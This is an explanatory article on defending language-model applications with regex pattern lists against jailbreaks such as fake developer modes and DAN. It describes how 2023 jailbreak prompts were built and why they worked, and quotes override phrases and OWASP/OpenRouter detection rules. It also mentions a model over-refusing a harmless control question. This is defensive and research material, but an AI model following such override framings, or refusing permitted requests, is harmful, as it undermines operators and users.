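# Blocking fake developer modes and other known jailbreak wording with pattern lists

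## Jailbreaks, prompt injection and filters that match known wording

A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a language model produce what its developer trained or told it to refuse. Some users disguise the request. Others claim that the rules no longer apply, telling the model that it is now in "developer mode", though no such mode exists, or that it is now a character without limits. People copy these prompts from one another, so the same wording recurs, which makes a simple defence possible. The operator of an application (whoever builds a product on top of the model) keeps a pattern list, a fixed set of words, phrases or search formulas. Software compares each message with the list and flags, alters or blocks any that match.

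### One stream of text

The model behind a chat assistant receives more than the user's message. The application puts a system prompt before the message, with the operator's standing instructions on the assistant's purpose, its tone and what it should avoid. If the assistant can search the web or open files, the application also adds whatever it retrieved. The model receives all of this as a single sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

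OpenAI publishes the exact message format for its gpt-oss models. Each message opens with a special marker and a role name (system, developer, user, assistant or tool), and further markers separate the role from the content and close the message. In one worked example, a system message gives dates and settings, a developer message asks for a friendly tone and describes some weather functions, and a user asks about San Francisco. The model's function call and the function's result follow, and the string ends where the model should begin the next assistant message. The developer message holds what most people call the system prompt. The application's code assigns the roles, so a user who types that they are a developer is still writing under the user label.

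When instructions conflict, the gpt-oss models rank them by role, with system at the top and tool output at the bottom. The models learned this ranking in training, though, and can fail to follow it. David C contrasts this with databases in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A database engine separates commands from stored data, and a programmer who uses parameterised queries can guarantee that the engine never runs a customer's input as a command. A language model has no such division and predicts the next token from all the text so far, whoever wrote it.

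So a model can mistake a sentence anywhere in the stream for an instruction. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) built probes that measure which role a model internally assigns to a stretch of text. They found that the text's style affected the assigned role more than its label did, so a model treats a web page command written in a user's style much as it would treat a command from the user. The degree of this confusion, measured before the model wrote its first token, predicted whether an attack would succeed.

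### Jailbreaks and injections

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of the application's operator. It is direct if the user types it, and indirect if the attacker hides it in material the model reads, such as a web page, an email or a CV. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score applicants. One applicant hides text in a CV telling the model to disregard its instructions and approve the candidate. The attack harms the recruiter, who is the user and has done nothing wrong.

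The terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" overlap because they classify attacks by different criteria. *SoK* (2026), a survey of injection techniques, defines a jailbreak by its goal and target (getting past the model's own safety training) and an injection by its mechanism (overriding an instruction that the model should have trusted). Some attacks are only one of the two. Coaxing forbidden content out of a model that has no system prompt is only a jailbreak, because there is no operator's instruction to override. If a user gets a shop's support bot to recommend a competitor, the attack is an injection, but safety training doesn't forbid anything in the answer.

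Writers do not agree on this usage. Willison (2024), a programmer who helped to popularise the term "prompt injection", complained that people keep using it when they mean jailbreaking. His test for prompt injection, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, is whether the application joins trusted and untrusted text. OWASP, a software security foundation, treats jailbreaking as one form of prompt injection in *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* (2025), but equates it with direct injection in a separate entry, *LLM01*. Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, objected that a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrongly filed jailbreaking under prompt injection. A later edition (NIST, 2025) defines a jailbreak as a direct attack by the user that aims to get around restrictions on the model's output. A test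 set with "injection" in its name may consist largely of jailbreaks, so readers cannot tell from the name alone what a filter's score on it means.

Jailbreaks and prompt injections share much of their wording. Either attack usually has to displace an instruction that the model would otherwise follow, and there are only a few obvious ways to try: tell the model to ignore what came before, give it a new identity, or claim a special mode or authority. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's example of direct injection opens with "ignore all previous instructions" and claims that the model is in "debug mode", which is fake developer mode under another name. Cloudflare's *How to prevent prompt injection* has two examples with nearly the same opening: a direct injection, which a student used to get Bing Chat to disclose part of its instructions, and an imagined indirect one on a LinkedIn profile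 page. Role-play personas and orders not to refuse began in jailbreak research, and *SoK* (2026) keeps them in its catalogue because they recur in injections. As IBM points out in *What is a prompt injection attack?*, an attacker can also jailbreak a model to get an injection past safeguards in the system prompt.

One entry in a pattern list can catch the same phrase in a jailbreak or a prompt injection, which is convenient for whoever maintains the list, but a match doesn't show why someone used the phrase. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), which describes a set of filters for AI agents, pairs attacks with innocent sentences that share their vocabulary. In one of the innocent sentences, a user asks the assistant to ignore an earlier question and change the subject.

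### Where the filters sit

For example, a customer of an online bookshop might ask the shop's assistant whether a novel is in stock and what reviewers thought of it.

When the message arrives at the shop's server, the input filter runs first. If the message matches a pattern, the server can return a preset reply without running the model. This one matches nothing, so the application places it after the system prompt and sends both to the model. The model responds with two tool calls, one to the stock database and one to a page of reviews. The application runs them and gets back text that strangers wrote.

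Suppose one reviewer has added a line telling AI assistants to send customers to a different shop. The input filter could not catch it, because the customer's message was harmless and the application had not yet retrieved the review. A second filter has to check tool results before the application passes them to the model. NIST lists removing instructions from third-party data as one defence against indirect injection.

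An output filter can also check the model's answer before the customer reads it. A list of jailbreak phrases is of little use here, since a harmful answer need not repeat the words that produced it. Output filters look instead for forbidden content, personal data, or passages of the system prompt. To detect such passages, NIST describes a check that compares short runs of words in the answer with the system prompt. According to Kumari, in *Explained*, OpenAI is developing classifiers that can act before the answer is finished; they monitor a model's internal signals while it writes and can block its tool calls.

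*SoK* (2025), a survey of filters against jailbreaks, puts the attacker's problem formally. Call the prompt P, the harmful goal G and the model's response R. Without a filter, the attack succeeds when a judge decides that R fulfils G. With an input filter, two conditions must hold together: the filter accepts P, and the judge still decides that R fulfils G. As a probability, that is

P(success) = P(filter accepts) × P(model complies, given that the filter accepted).

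The second factor is how often the model complies with attacks that get past the filter. This rate is easy to get wrong because those attacks may be harder or easier for the model to refuse than attacks in general.

### Filtering is not refusal

A blocked message and a refusal can look identical on screen, but the model itself writes a refusal, because its developer trained it to decline certain requests. The model can respond to what a request means, even if nobody listed the wording beforehand. NIST describes two ways manual jailbreaks get around refusals. An attack may make the model's training to follow instructions conflict with its training to refuse, as role-play does, or it may put the request in a form that the model understands but that safety training did not cover.

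A pattern list works outside the model and takes no account of meaning. The same text always produces the same result, and no argument or invented persona changes that. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations* (2025) groups such filters with other "prompt-level" defences, which work with any model and which operators can update as attacks change. This is especially useful to a company that rents its model, because it usually cannot retrain the model but can add a pattern to the list the same day.

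Sources disagree about how useful filters that match known wording are. NIST includes keyword-based detection among the tools available once a model is in use. OWASP accepts that checks on input help against injection, but says that preventing jailbreaking effectively requires continuing updates to the model's training. David C tells developers to be wary of blocking known phrases, since an attacker can rephrase them in endless ways.

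### Regular expressions

The search formulas in a pattern list are mostly regular expressions, or regexes. A regex describes a set of character strings, and a program searches a text for any member of the set. Suppose a town library wants to send a standard reply to everyone who asks when it is open. It might search incoming messages for this:

`\b(opening|closing)\s+(hours?|times?)\b`

Ordinary letters match themselves. The upright bar means "or", and the brackets mark where the choice begins and ends, so the first word may be "opening" or "closing". `\s` matches a space, tab or line break, and the plus sign after it means "one or more". A question mark makes the character before it optional, so the pattern matches both "hour" and "hours". `\b` marks the edge of a word, which keeps the pattern from matching inside "reopening hours". Most filters also use a setting that ignores the difference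 between capital and small letters.

The pattern matches "opening hours" and "Closing  time", even with the double space. It misses "When do you open?", which means the same thing. It also matches a schoolchild's question about the opening hours of the Battle of the Somme, so the child gets the library's timetable. Developers write their rules against jailbreaks in the same notation, often with a few more symbols. For example, a dot stands for any character, and `.{0,20}` allows up to twenty characters between two words.

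### Measuring a filter

A small invented test shows how testers count the library's two kinds of mistake. Someone runs a filter over 100 attacks and 900 harmless messages.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 72 | 28 | 100 |
| Harmless messages | 18 | 882 | 900 |

Recall is the share of attacks that the filter catches, here 72 of 100, or 72%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags, here 18 of 900, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are attacks, here 72 of 90, or 80%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.80 × 0.72 / (0.80 + 0.72), or about 0.76. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two figures, so a filter cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything or almost nothing.

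Precision and F1 depend on the share of messages that are attacks, so test scores can be misleading elsewhere. In this test, one message in ten was an attack. If a real service gets 100 attacks in 100,000 messages, the same filter still catches 72 of them, but it also wrongly flags 2% of the other 99,900, which is 1,998 false alarms. Precision falls from 80% to about 3.5%.

None of these figures measures how the model responds. For that, testers use the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts in which the model gives the forbidden answer. Suppose that without the filter, the model would give the forbidden answer to 20 of the 100 attacks, an ASR of 20%. If 13 of those 20 are among the 72 that the filter catches, the filter lowers the ASR to 7%. But if the model would have refused all 72 anyway, the ASR stays at 20%, even though recall is still 72%. The second case is plausible for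 a list of famous phrases. Kumari notes that developers keep updating their safeguards as new techniques appear. A newer model may therefore already refuse wording that is old enough to be on a list.

Published results do not always include all of these numbers. According to Kumari, Anthropic tested its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that learn from examples instead of matching fixed strings, on 10,000 jailbreak prompts and reported an ASR of 86% without them and 4.4% with them. Those percentages do not show how often the classifiers block harmless messages, and a filter that blocked every message would have an ASR of zero.

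## Fake developer modes and related framings in 1,405 collected prompts

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is a good record of the wording people used in 2023, which anyone writing a pattern list needs to know. It covers 15,140 prompts that people shared online between December 2022 and December 2023, collected from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers (group chats that people join by invitation), three prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets. The researchers counted 1,405 of the prompts, about 9%, as jailbreaks.

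A prompt generally counted as a jailbreak if its poster had tagged it as one or put it in a place for sharing jailbreaks. As a check, three people labelled 400 randomly chosen prompts, half of them jailbreaks, and agreed with each other almost perfectly. The collection leaves out prompts that people typed but didn't share, so it is a better guide to which texts were popular than to how often anyone used them.

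Of the 803 accounts that posted a jailbreak, 632 posted only one, but 28 kept posting them for more than 100 days. The most active account, on Discord, posted 36 prompts over 250 days and soon switched its target from GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

### Sorting prompts by shared text

Shen and colleagues grouped the jailbreaks by how much text they had in common. For each pair they worked out the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. "Opening hours" becomes "opening times" after four substitutions. Long prompts naturally need more edits than short ones, so the distance has to become a similarity score before anyone can compare pairs. A common formula is

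similarity = 1 − distance / length of the longer text,

which gives the two library phrases 1 − 4/13, or about 0.69.

The researchers linked two prompts if their similarity was above 0.5. This produced roughly 4,500 links out of nearly a million possible ones (0.457%). They then ran the Louvain algorithm, which searches for groups with many links inside them and few between them. Each prompt starts as its own group. The algorithm moves prompts into neighbouring groups as long as this raises a score called modularity (the share of links inside groups, minus the share expected if links were random). It then treats each group as a single point and repeats the process.

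The result was 131 families. Three other algorithms gave between 127 and 140, so the choice of algorithm made little difference. The number does depend on the 0.5 threshold, which the researchers chose after looking at the distribution of scores.

The procedure groups prompts by shared characters and ignores meaning. A well-known prompt rewritten in new words would probably land in another family, and "dan", the name of the best-known jailbreak character, is a typical word in four of the 11 largest families. The total of 131 families is therefore not a count of techniques. Shared characters are still the right measure for a pattern list, because a list also matches characters.

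About nine families in ten had fewer than nine prompts. On average, two accounts posted the prompts in such a family, on two sites or servers, and the family lasted 42 days. The larger families averaged 24 accounts, seven sources and 208 days. These are the 11 largest, under the names that Shen and colleagues gave them:

| Family | Main device | Mean length (tokens) | Accounts | First and last seen, 2023 |
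|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced | Fake developer mode | 934 | 40 | 8 Feb – 15 Nov |
| Toxic | Answers full of swearing | 514 | 39 | 11 Mar – 7 Dec |
| Basic | The character DAN | 426 | 39 | 8 Jan – 11 Oct |
| Start Prompt | A special opening text that sets the model's behaviour | 1,122 | 35 | 10 Feb – 20 Oct |
| Exception | A conversation exempt from the usual ethics | 588 | 32 | 16 Aug – 17 Dec |
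| Anarchy | Amoral answers | 328 | 22 | 3 Apr – 9 Sep |
| Narrative | Answers in the form of a story | 1,050 | 24 | 28 May – 18 Dec |
| Opposite | A second character who contradicts the first | 454 | 14 | 8 Jan – 20 Aug |
| Guidelines | New guidelines in place of the developer's | 496 | 16 | 16 Feb – 6 Sep |
| Fictional | Invented characters, such as an evil twin | 647 | 16 | 9 Mar – 29 Nov |
| Virtualization | A fictional world or simulated machine | 850 | 7 | 28 Feb – 7 May |

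### The parts of a developer-mode prompt

The most typical prompt in the developer-mode family begins by telling the model to ignore all earlier instructions. In a chat product, those instructions come from the operator, so this opening is an attempt at prompt injection inside a jailbreak.

The writer then invents a product history in which OpenAI introduced a developer mode in 2022 to test the model for bias and help build content filters, users loved it, and OpenAI took it away. The model has no record of this, which the writer explains by saying that the model's training data ended in 2021, so it probably hasn't heard of the mode.

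The history sets up a claim of privilege, namely that special policies have replaced OpenAI's normal ones, that the output is only for benchmarking, and that the user consents to content the model would not normally produce.

Next, the writer demands two answers to every question, the normal ChatGPT answer and one labeled as developer-mode output. A model can then write its usual refusal in the first slot and still have a second, already labeled slot to fill.

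Much of the remaining text forbids the model to refuse. It tells the model to obey every order, make up whatever it doesn't know and never mention that it is pretending. The writer warns that the model may be disabled forever if it fails to comply. Because the model is told to make things up, any forbidden answer it gives may be wrong.

These parts make the prompts long, with an average of 934 tokens against 426 for the basic DAN prompts. People copied the long text fairly faithfully. On a measure of how tightly a family's prompts link to each other, developer mode scored 0.878, basic DAN 0.686 and the Exception family 0.463. Shen and colleagues also listed the ten terms that best set each family apart from the others, and those for developer mode are almost all variations on "developer mode" and "mode enabled". This makes it easy to write rules that match the family.

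Jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached prompt-sharing websites an average of 23 days later. The basic DAN prompt appeared on Reddit on 8 January 2023, and the first developer-mode prompt in the collection dates from a month later. On 13 April, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) took four of the top-ranked prompts on JailbreakChat, a site where visitors voted on jailbreaks, for their experiments in *Jailbroken*. Two of the four were developer-mode prompts.

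The Anarchy prompts began on Discord, where posters asked each other not to share them on public sites in case someone detected them. The prompts took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 to reach Reddit, so a list compiled from public posts would have been months behind.

### DAN and its relatives

DAN stands for "do anything now". The user tells ChatGPT to become a character called DAN who is free of OpenAI's rules, and repeats the point many times. This new identity replaces the false claim about the product that developer mode relies on. In the most typical version, the character starts with ten points, loses five for each refusal and gains five for each answer. If the model drops the act, the user tells it to stay in character.

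Like developer-mode prompts, opposite-character prompts call for two answers. The first speaker answers normally, and the second has to contradict the first. In one example, the second speaker is a character whose name stands for "no restrictions and filters". The prompt includes no product history or claim that OpenAI ever approved of the character.

In a virtual-machine prompt, the writer describes a fictional world or asks the model to act as a computer, then puts the other instructions inside that simulation. The prompt presents the harmful request as another event in the simulation.

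The claimed exception is closer to developer mode, because the writer asserts that the usual rules have changed. But the writer just says that this conversation is exempt from normal AI ethics, without giving a reason. The typical example continues as a long sexual role-play. Shen and colleagues found all the prompts in this family on one site, FlowGPT, where people published prompts for others to use.

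People combined these devices. In the typical developer-mode prompt, users also asked the model to simulate the mode inside a virtual machine, and in one DAN variant they told it to give both a "classic" and a "jailbreak" answer. The researchers also mapped the prompts by meaning, and most of the jailbreaks were close to ordinary game and story prompts in which a user asks ChatGPT to play a character. A filter that tries to block DAN by looking for role-play would therefore likely block some of those ordinary prompts too.

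### How well the framings worked in 2023

To see whether the prompts worked, Shen and colleagues chose five from each of the 11 families: the earliest, the latest, the most typical and two at random. They paired each prompt with 390 questions that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited, 30 in each of 13 areas, and tried each combination five times, for a total of 107,250 attempts per model. A language model judged whether each reply answered the question, with about 90% accuracy on a sample the researchers had labelled by hand.

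The March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions with no jailbreak, 68.5% with the average jailbreak and 99.8% with the best one. The best developer-mode prompt reached 99.4% on GPT-3.5 and 98.9% on GPT-4. It reached between 86% and 91% on four other models of the time.

The averages can mislead because the 13 areas include things that the models were quite willing to do. GPT-3.5 answered 96.7% of the questions about political lobbying without any jailbreak, and jailbreaks lowered the figure because the model, when playing some of the characters, refused to discuss anything outside the role. The results for illegal activity are more informative, with the ASR rising from 5.3% without a jailbreak to 51.7% with the average one and 100% with the best. The figures for the best prompt also overstate an attacker's likely success, because the researchers chose that prompt after seeing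 the results.

Wei and colleagues ran a smaller and harder test with 32 harmful requests, taken or adapted from the model developers' safety tests, and read the replies themselves. GPT-4 answered one request when asked directly, but 17 and 16 with the two developer-mode prompts. With the same prompts, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 25 and 31, while Claude v1.3 answered none with one prompt and three with the other.

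A prompt's popularity had little to do with how often it worked. Shen and colleagues suggest that prompts spread when they work, but their results support this only weakly. They tested 129 prompts from outside the 11 largest families on GPT-3.5, and the average attack success rate was 64.4%, only four points lower than for prompts in those families. Sixteen of the 129 succeeded more than 95% of the time. Prompt length made no clear difference either. By November 2023 most of the tested prompts had stopped working on ChatGPT, although paraphrasing made some of them work again.

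### Why a false claim could work

A user cannot switch a model into another mode by typing, because the same model with the same parameters processes every message. But the model's answer depends on all the text it has received, so a false claim that the mode has changed can still make a forbidden answer more likely.

Wei and colleagues explain this with two hypotheses, which correspond to the two ways around refusals in NIST's account. They call the first competing objectives. A model's training to refuse can conflict with its training to continue text plausibly, as well as with its training to follow instructions. For example, an attacker can ask the model to begin its reply with a cheerful agreement. This looks like a harmless request about style, which the model has been trained to follow. Once the model has written the agreement, a refusal would be a very odd continuation.

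They tested the idea by changing one detail at a time. When GPT-4 had to begin its reply by agreeing to the request, it answered 7 of the 32 harmful requests. When it had to begin with just "Hello!", it answered 2. It answered 8 when told not to use apologies, disclaimers or the usual vocabulary of refusal, and none when given the opposite instructions. The numbers are small but suggest that the specific wording mattered and that extra instructions alone were not enough.

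Wei and colleagues point out that the DAN prompt uses both methods. Its dense rules exploit the model's training to follow instructions, and the label at the start of DAN's answer exploits its training to continue text. The developer-mode prompt does the same with its ban on refusing and its labelled second answer. On this account, the product history mostly serves to make the compliant answer fit the text before it, which doesn't require the model to "believe" the story in any deep sense.

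The conflict goes back to how developers train these models. Wei and colleagues point to the method behind InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model on which GPT-4 builds. Roughly, training tries to raise the value of

reward − β × (drift from the original model) + γ × (fit to ordinary text).

The reward is higher for responses that people prefer, including refusals of harmful requests. β and γ weight the other two terms, which keep the model from losing what it learned earlier. Those terms also preserve its tendency to continue a text in the most likely way, which conflicts somewhat with refusal even during safety training. A bigger model trained the same way would have the same conflict.

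The second hypothesis is mismatched generalisation. A model learns language from a huge and varied body of text, but its safety training covers much less. The clearest example is Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. GPT-4 answered 11 of the 32 requests when the researchers encoded them and asked for encoded replies. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only one, apparently because it could not read the encoding. Wei and colleagues classify the popular role-play jailbreaks mainly under competing objectives, though a long story about a withdrawn product mode may also be unlike most safety training data.

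They could not inspect the training of GPT-4 or Claude, so their evidence is indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the two causes as a prominent hypothesis. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) studies mismatched generalisation by combining attacks that a model can resist separately, on the theory that the combination falls outside the model's safety training.

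Anthropic seems to have trained Claude v1.3 specifically to refuse harmful role-play. The model resisted nearly all the role-play jailbreaks, but it also refused a harmless control question under the same prompts. For every one of the 32 harmful requests, at least one of the 28 attacks in the experiment still worked. Like a pattern list, training against one kind of framing blocked some innocent messages and did nothing about attacks of a different kind.

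### Training models to rank instructions

A more general defense is to train the model to rank instructions by their source, as OpenAI did with the gpt-oss models. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares a language model to an operating system that runs every program in "kernel mode", with access to everything. Real operating systems give programs different privileges. *The Instruction Hierarchy* similarly proposes training language models to defer to the more privileged source when instructions conflict.

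According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), researchers first tried to train a model to follow an instruction hierarchy in 2024. The hierarchy had three levels of privilege, and they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on artificial examples in which instructions at different levels conflicted.

A user who writes a fake developer mode prompt may claim OpenAI's authority, invent a history and declare every earlier instruction cancelled, but the application still labels the message as the user's. A model that has learned the ranking should treat the claim as something a user typed and keep following the system prompt. Since the label stays the same however the user words the claim, this defence is much more likely than a pattern list to work against paraphrases.

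However, *When Context Gets Root* (2026) stresses that this protection depends on correct labels. Developers teach models to give privileged text more weight, and ordinary training conversations reinforce the habit because the model nearly always obeys the system prompt in them. If an attacker puts text under a privileged label, or forges the markers that surround one, the same habit helps the attacker. Even a correct label may not be enough, given the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured.

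A ranking settles conflicts between messages, but if a user asks for something harmful and there is no system prompt, there may be no higher-ranked message to prefer. The model then has to rely on its safety training. The published training methods also use few levels. The 2026 paper on multi-level hierarchies found none with more than three or four and proposed one with five.

### The old framings on newer models

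By late 2025 many commercial models resisted these framings well. Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *aiXamine*, tested models with attacks of the types that Wei and colleagues had described, as one of three jailbreak tests. The other two use coded messages and prompts that an attacking model keeps rewriting. Here are five of the results, on a scale where 100 is safest:

| Model | Attack types from *Jailbroken* | Average of all three tests |
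|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.5 | 98.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 98.8 | 90.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 94.9 | 70.3 |
| GPT-4o | 84.2 | 51.4 |
| Grok 3 mini | 68.4 | 47.4 |

The first column combines role-play with other attacks, so it has no separate figure for developer mode. The researchers also left the providers' content filters on, so the filters may account for part of the good scores. Still, the gap between the columns is large for several models. Gemini 3 Flash did well against the 2023 attack types but much worse once the other two tests were counted, so a good score against old prompts is weak evidence of how a model will handle new ones.

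More recent tests also found fixed wording less effective than other attacks. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found fixed templates the least effective of four kinds of attack on those two models, behind persuasion and methods that adapt to the model's replies. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested the "ignore previous instructions" formula as an indirect injection against AI agents. The formula succeeded in 0.0% of cases on GPT-5 mini, 0.5% on GPT-5.1 and 0.4% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Attacks designed for the specific situation succeeded in 2.1%, 5.6% and 3.0% of cases, respectively.

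So if an operator rents one of these models, a rule against famous phrases will mostly stop messages that the model would have refused anyway. This is less true of some small open models that operators run on their own hardware. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, put 70 harmful questions to 59 such models, both directly and inside a fixed set of human-written jailbreak templates. With the templates, the attack success rate (ASR) ranged from about 1% on Gemma-2B-it to 72% on SmolLM-1.7B-Instruct.

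Some of the low figures have little to do with safety. MobiLlama-1B-Chat answered 64% of the harmful questions when Wang and colleagues asked them directly, but only 9% when they used the templates. The researchers think such models fail to follow long, complicated prompts. Blocking the templates would do little for an operator of that model, because most of the harmful answers come from plain questions that contain no jailbreak wording.

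## How a published pattern list blocks these framings

Operators who want to block well-known jailbreak wording can use published rules. OWASP's *LLM Prompt Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* includes a small Python filter that any developer can copy. The cheat sheet belongs to a series of concise OWASP guides on particular security topics, so its code is better treated as an example than as a finished product. OpenRouter, which forwards applications' requests to models from many providers, offers its customers a larger filter that builds on the cheat sheet.

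### Four rules from OWASP

The OWASP filter has these four regexes, along with a check for scrambled spellings of six words such as "ignore":

```
ignore\s+(all\s+)?previous\s+instructions?
you\s+are\s+now\s+(in\s+)?developer\s+mode
system\s+override
reveal\s+prompt
```

The program searches each message for these patterns, ignoring capitalization. If any pattern matches, the application replies that it cannot process the request, and the model never receives the message.

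The developer-mode rule breaks down like this, from left to right:

| Piece | What it matches |
|---|---|
| `you` | The letters y, o and u, in that order |
| `\s+` | A gap of one or more spaces, tabs or line breaks |
| `are\s+now\s+` | "are", a gap, "now", a gap |
| `(in\s+)?` | "in" and a gap, or nothing at all |
| `developer\s+mode` | "developer", a gap, "mode" |

In the library's regex, the question mark made a single letter optional. Here it follows a pair of brackets, so it makes everything inside them optional. The gap after "in" has to be inside the brackets. Otherwise, the rule would require two gaps in a row whenever "in" was missing, and it would miss "you are now developer mode" typed with single spaces.

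The rule describes just two phrases, "you are now in developer mode" and "you are now developer mode", in any capitalization and with gaps of any length between words. It has no `\b` at the end, so it also matches if the last word is "model" or "modes".

The rule can match anywhere in a message, even in the middle of a prompt hundreds of words long. The program tries to match it from the first character, and if that fails, it moves along one character and tries again. In "Are you ready? You are now in developer mode", the first "you" doesn't lead to a match because the next word starts with "r" where the rule needs an "a". The program then finds the full phrase in the second sentence.

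### The stock phrase and the 2023 wording

"You are now in developer mode" is the phrase that OWASP uses in its own example of an attack. The prompts that people copied in 2023 put the claim differently, with the words "with Developer Mode enabled". That fits the typical terms that Shen and colleagues listed for the family. Here is what the four regexes do with the two phrases:

| Rule | "You are now in developer mode" | "with Developer Mode enabled" |
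|---|---|---|
| `ignore\s+(all\s+)?previous\s+instructions?` | No match | No match |
| `you\s+are\s+now\s+(in\s+)?developer\s+mode` | Match | No match |
| `system\s+override` | No match | No match |
| `reveal\s+prompt` | No match | No match |

The capitals in the 2023 wording make no difference. The words "Developer Mode" fit the end of the second rule, but the rule also requires "you are now" before them, so it doesn't match. The spelling check doesn't catch either phrase.

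So a filter with a rule written specifically for developer mode misses the phrase that identifies the best-known developer-mode prompts. It could still block some of them, because the typical one opens with an order to ignore earlier instructions, and a copy that used the exact words of the first rule would be blocked.

The cheat sheet also has a scoring step for messages that pass the filter. A message gets two points for each of the phrases "ignore instructions", "developer mode" and "reveal prompt", and one point for each of six terms that include "password" and "admin". At three points, the application holds the message for a person to review. The 2023 wording gets only two points on its own, but it would go to a reviewer if the same message also mentioned a password. OWASP treats "developer mode" as suspicious wherever it occurs, but not as enough to trigger a review by itself. That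 seems reasonable, because people also use the phrase when they write about their phones.

OWASP supplies 14 phrases for developers to test on the finished filter. The four regexes match four of these phrases, each of which contains either "ignore all previous instructions" or the stock developer-mode phrase. The spelling check brings the total to eight. Some of the six phrases that the filter misses use techniques that the cheat sheet describes elsewhere, such as encoding.

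### OpenRouter's 33 rules

OpenRouter's *Changelog* (2026) records the regex filter as a new option on 10 April. By July, OpenRouter's *Prompt Injection Detection*, the guide to the feature, listed 33 rules in nine categories. OpenRouter derived them from the OWASP cheat sheet and other resources. These are the categories, with the part of a jailbreak prompt that each comes closest to:

| Category | Rules | What the rules are meant to catch | Closest part of a jailbreak prompt |
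|---|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction override | 7 | Orders to ignore, forget or replace earlier instructions | The opening of a developer-mode prompt |
| Developer or admin mode activation | 3 | Claims that the model is in a privileged mode, and orders to enter one | The fake mode |
| System override | 2 | The words "system override", and orders to override rules | The claim that special policies have replaced the normal ones |
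| Prompt extraction | 5 | Requests to reveal or repeat the system prompt | None (this is prompt injection) |
| Role manipulation | 4 | A new identity, or a claim that the model's limits are gone | The character without limits |
| DAN-style jailbreaks | 2 | DAN together with "do anything now", and mentions of a jailbreak mode or prompt | The character DAN |
| Safety bypass | 3 | Orders to bypass, disable or ignore safety measures | The claimed exception |
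| Tag injection and role spoofing | 5 | Typed labels that imitate system or assistant messages | None in the 2023 families |
| Control token injection | 2 | Typed copies of the special markers that separate messages | None in the 2023 families |

All four OWASP rules have a counterpart here. OpenRouter kept the developer-mode rule exactly as it was and widened some of the others considerably. The OWASP rule against "ignore previous instructions" covers four phrases, because "all" is optional and "instructions" may be singular or plural. OpenRouter's version accepts "prior" as well as "previous", allows any one of 15 adjectives such as "safety" or "original", and has five nouns where OWASP has one. The number of phrases is the product of the choices:

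2 ("all" or nothing) × 2 ("previous" or "prior") × 16 (15 adjectives or none) × 10 (five nouns, singular or plural) = 640.

One line of code covers all 640 phrases. The main advantage of regexes over a plain list of phrases is that each new choice multiplies the number of phrases covered instead of adding one. But these phrases all use the same verb and word order. A different verb needs its own rule, and OpenRouter has separate ones for "disregard" and "forget".

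The three rules against special modes cover only ten phrases. Two come from the OWASP rule, and the other eight combine "enter" or "activate" with one of four mode names, including "developer", "admin" and "debug". Open Identity Platform (2026) publishes a rule for its own gateway that matches the same "you are now in" followed by developer, DAN or god mode. Lists that start from the same few phrases may well share the same gaps, so running two of them probably adds less protection than their combined length suggests.

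None of the 33 rules targets the developer-mode prompt's invented product history, the user's supposed consent, the demand for two answers or the threat to disable the model. Rules for these parts would be hard to write because the sentences are mostly ordinary English. A pattern that matched the story of OpenAI introducing a developer mode would also match a news article debunking it.

The filter doesn't need a rule for every part of a prompt, because one match blocks the whole message. This makes long prompts easier to block, since a full developer-mode prompt copied word for word gives the rules many chances to match, while a single sentence claiming the same privilege gives them perhaps one.

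### Narrow rules and broad ones

The writer of a rule has to decide how much of a phrase to require. Zeph's *patterns.rs* (2026), the pattern file of an open-source program for AI agents, contains the rule `developer\s+mode`, which requires no other words around the phrase. It therefore matches every mention of developer mode, including the 2023 wording and a question about how to enable it on a phone.

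The two lists also differ on role-play. Zeph has a rule that matches "you are now" in any context. Cloudera's *Content filters in Guardrails*, a manual for a commercial product, lists "you are now" and "act as" as examples of phrases to block. Rules this broad are bound to block some of the ordinary role-play that Shen and colleagues found to be very similar to jailbreaks.

OpenRouter's rule for false identities looks for "you are now" and at least one more word, followed within about forty characters by a suspicious expression such as "unrestricted" or "no rules". It would match "you are now a pirate captain with no rules" but not "you are now a pirate captain". OpenRouter's rule for DAN requires the name in capitals, followed by "do anything now". Zeph's rule ignores capitalization and needs only the name, so it also matches any message that mentions a man called Dan.

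Zeph's breadth is easier to defend because its developer describes the scanner as advisory and leaves enforcement to a separate part of the program that blocks tools. A broad rule does little damage if a match leads to a warning or, as in OWASP's scoring step, counts towards a human review, but it would be a nuisance if every match blocked a paying customer.

The seven rules in the last two categories deal with forged role labels and message markers. A user may type these hoping the model will treat the next words as the operator's. OpenRouter has one rule for the markers of several common formats and another for those of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose markers use unusual characters.

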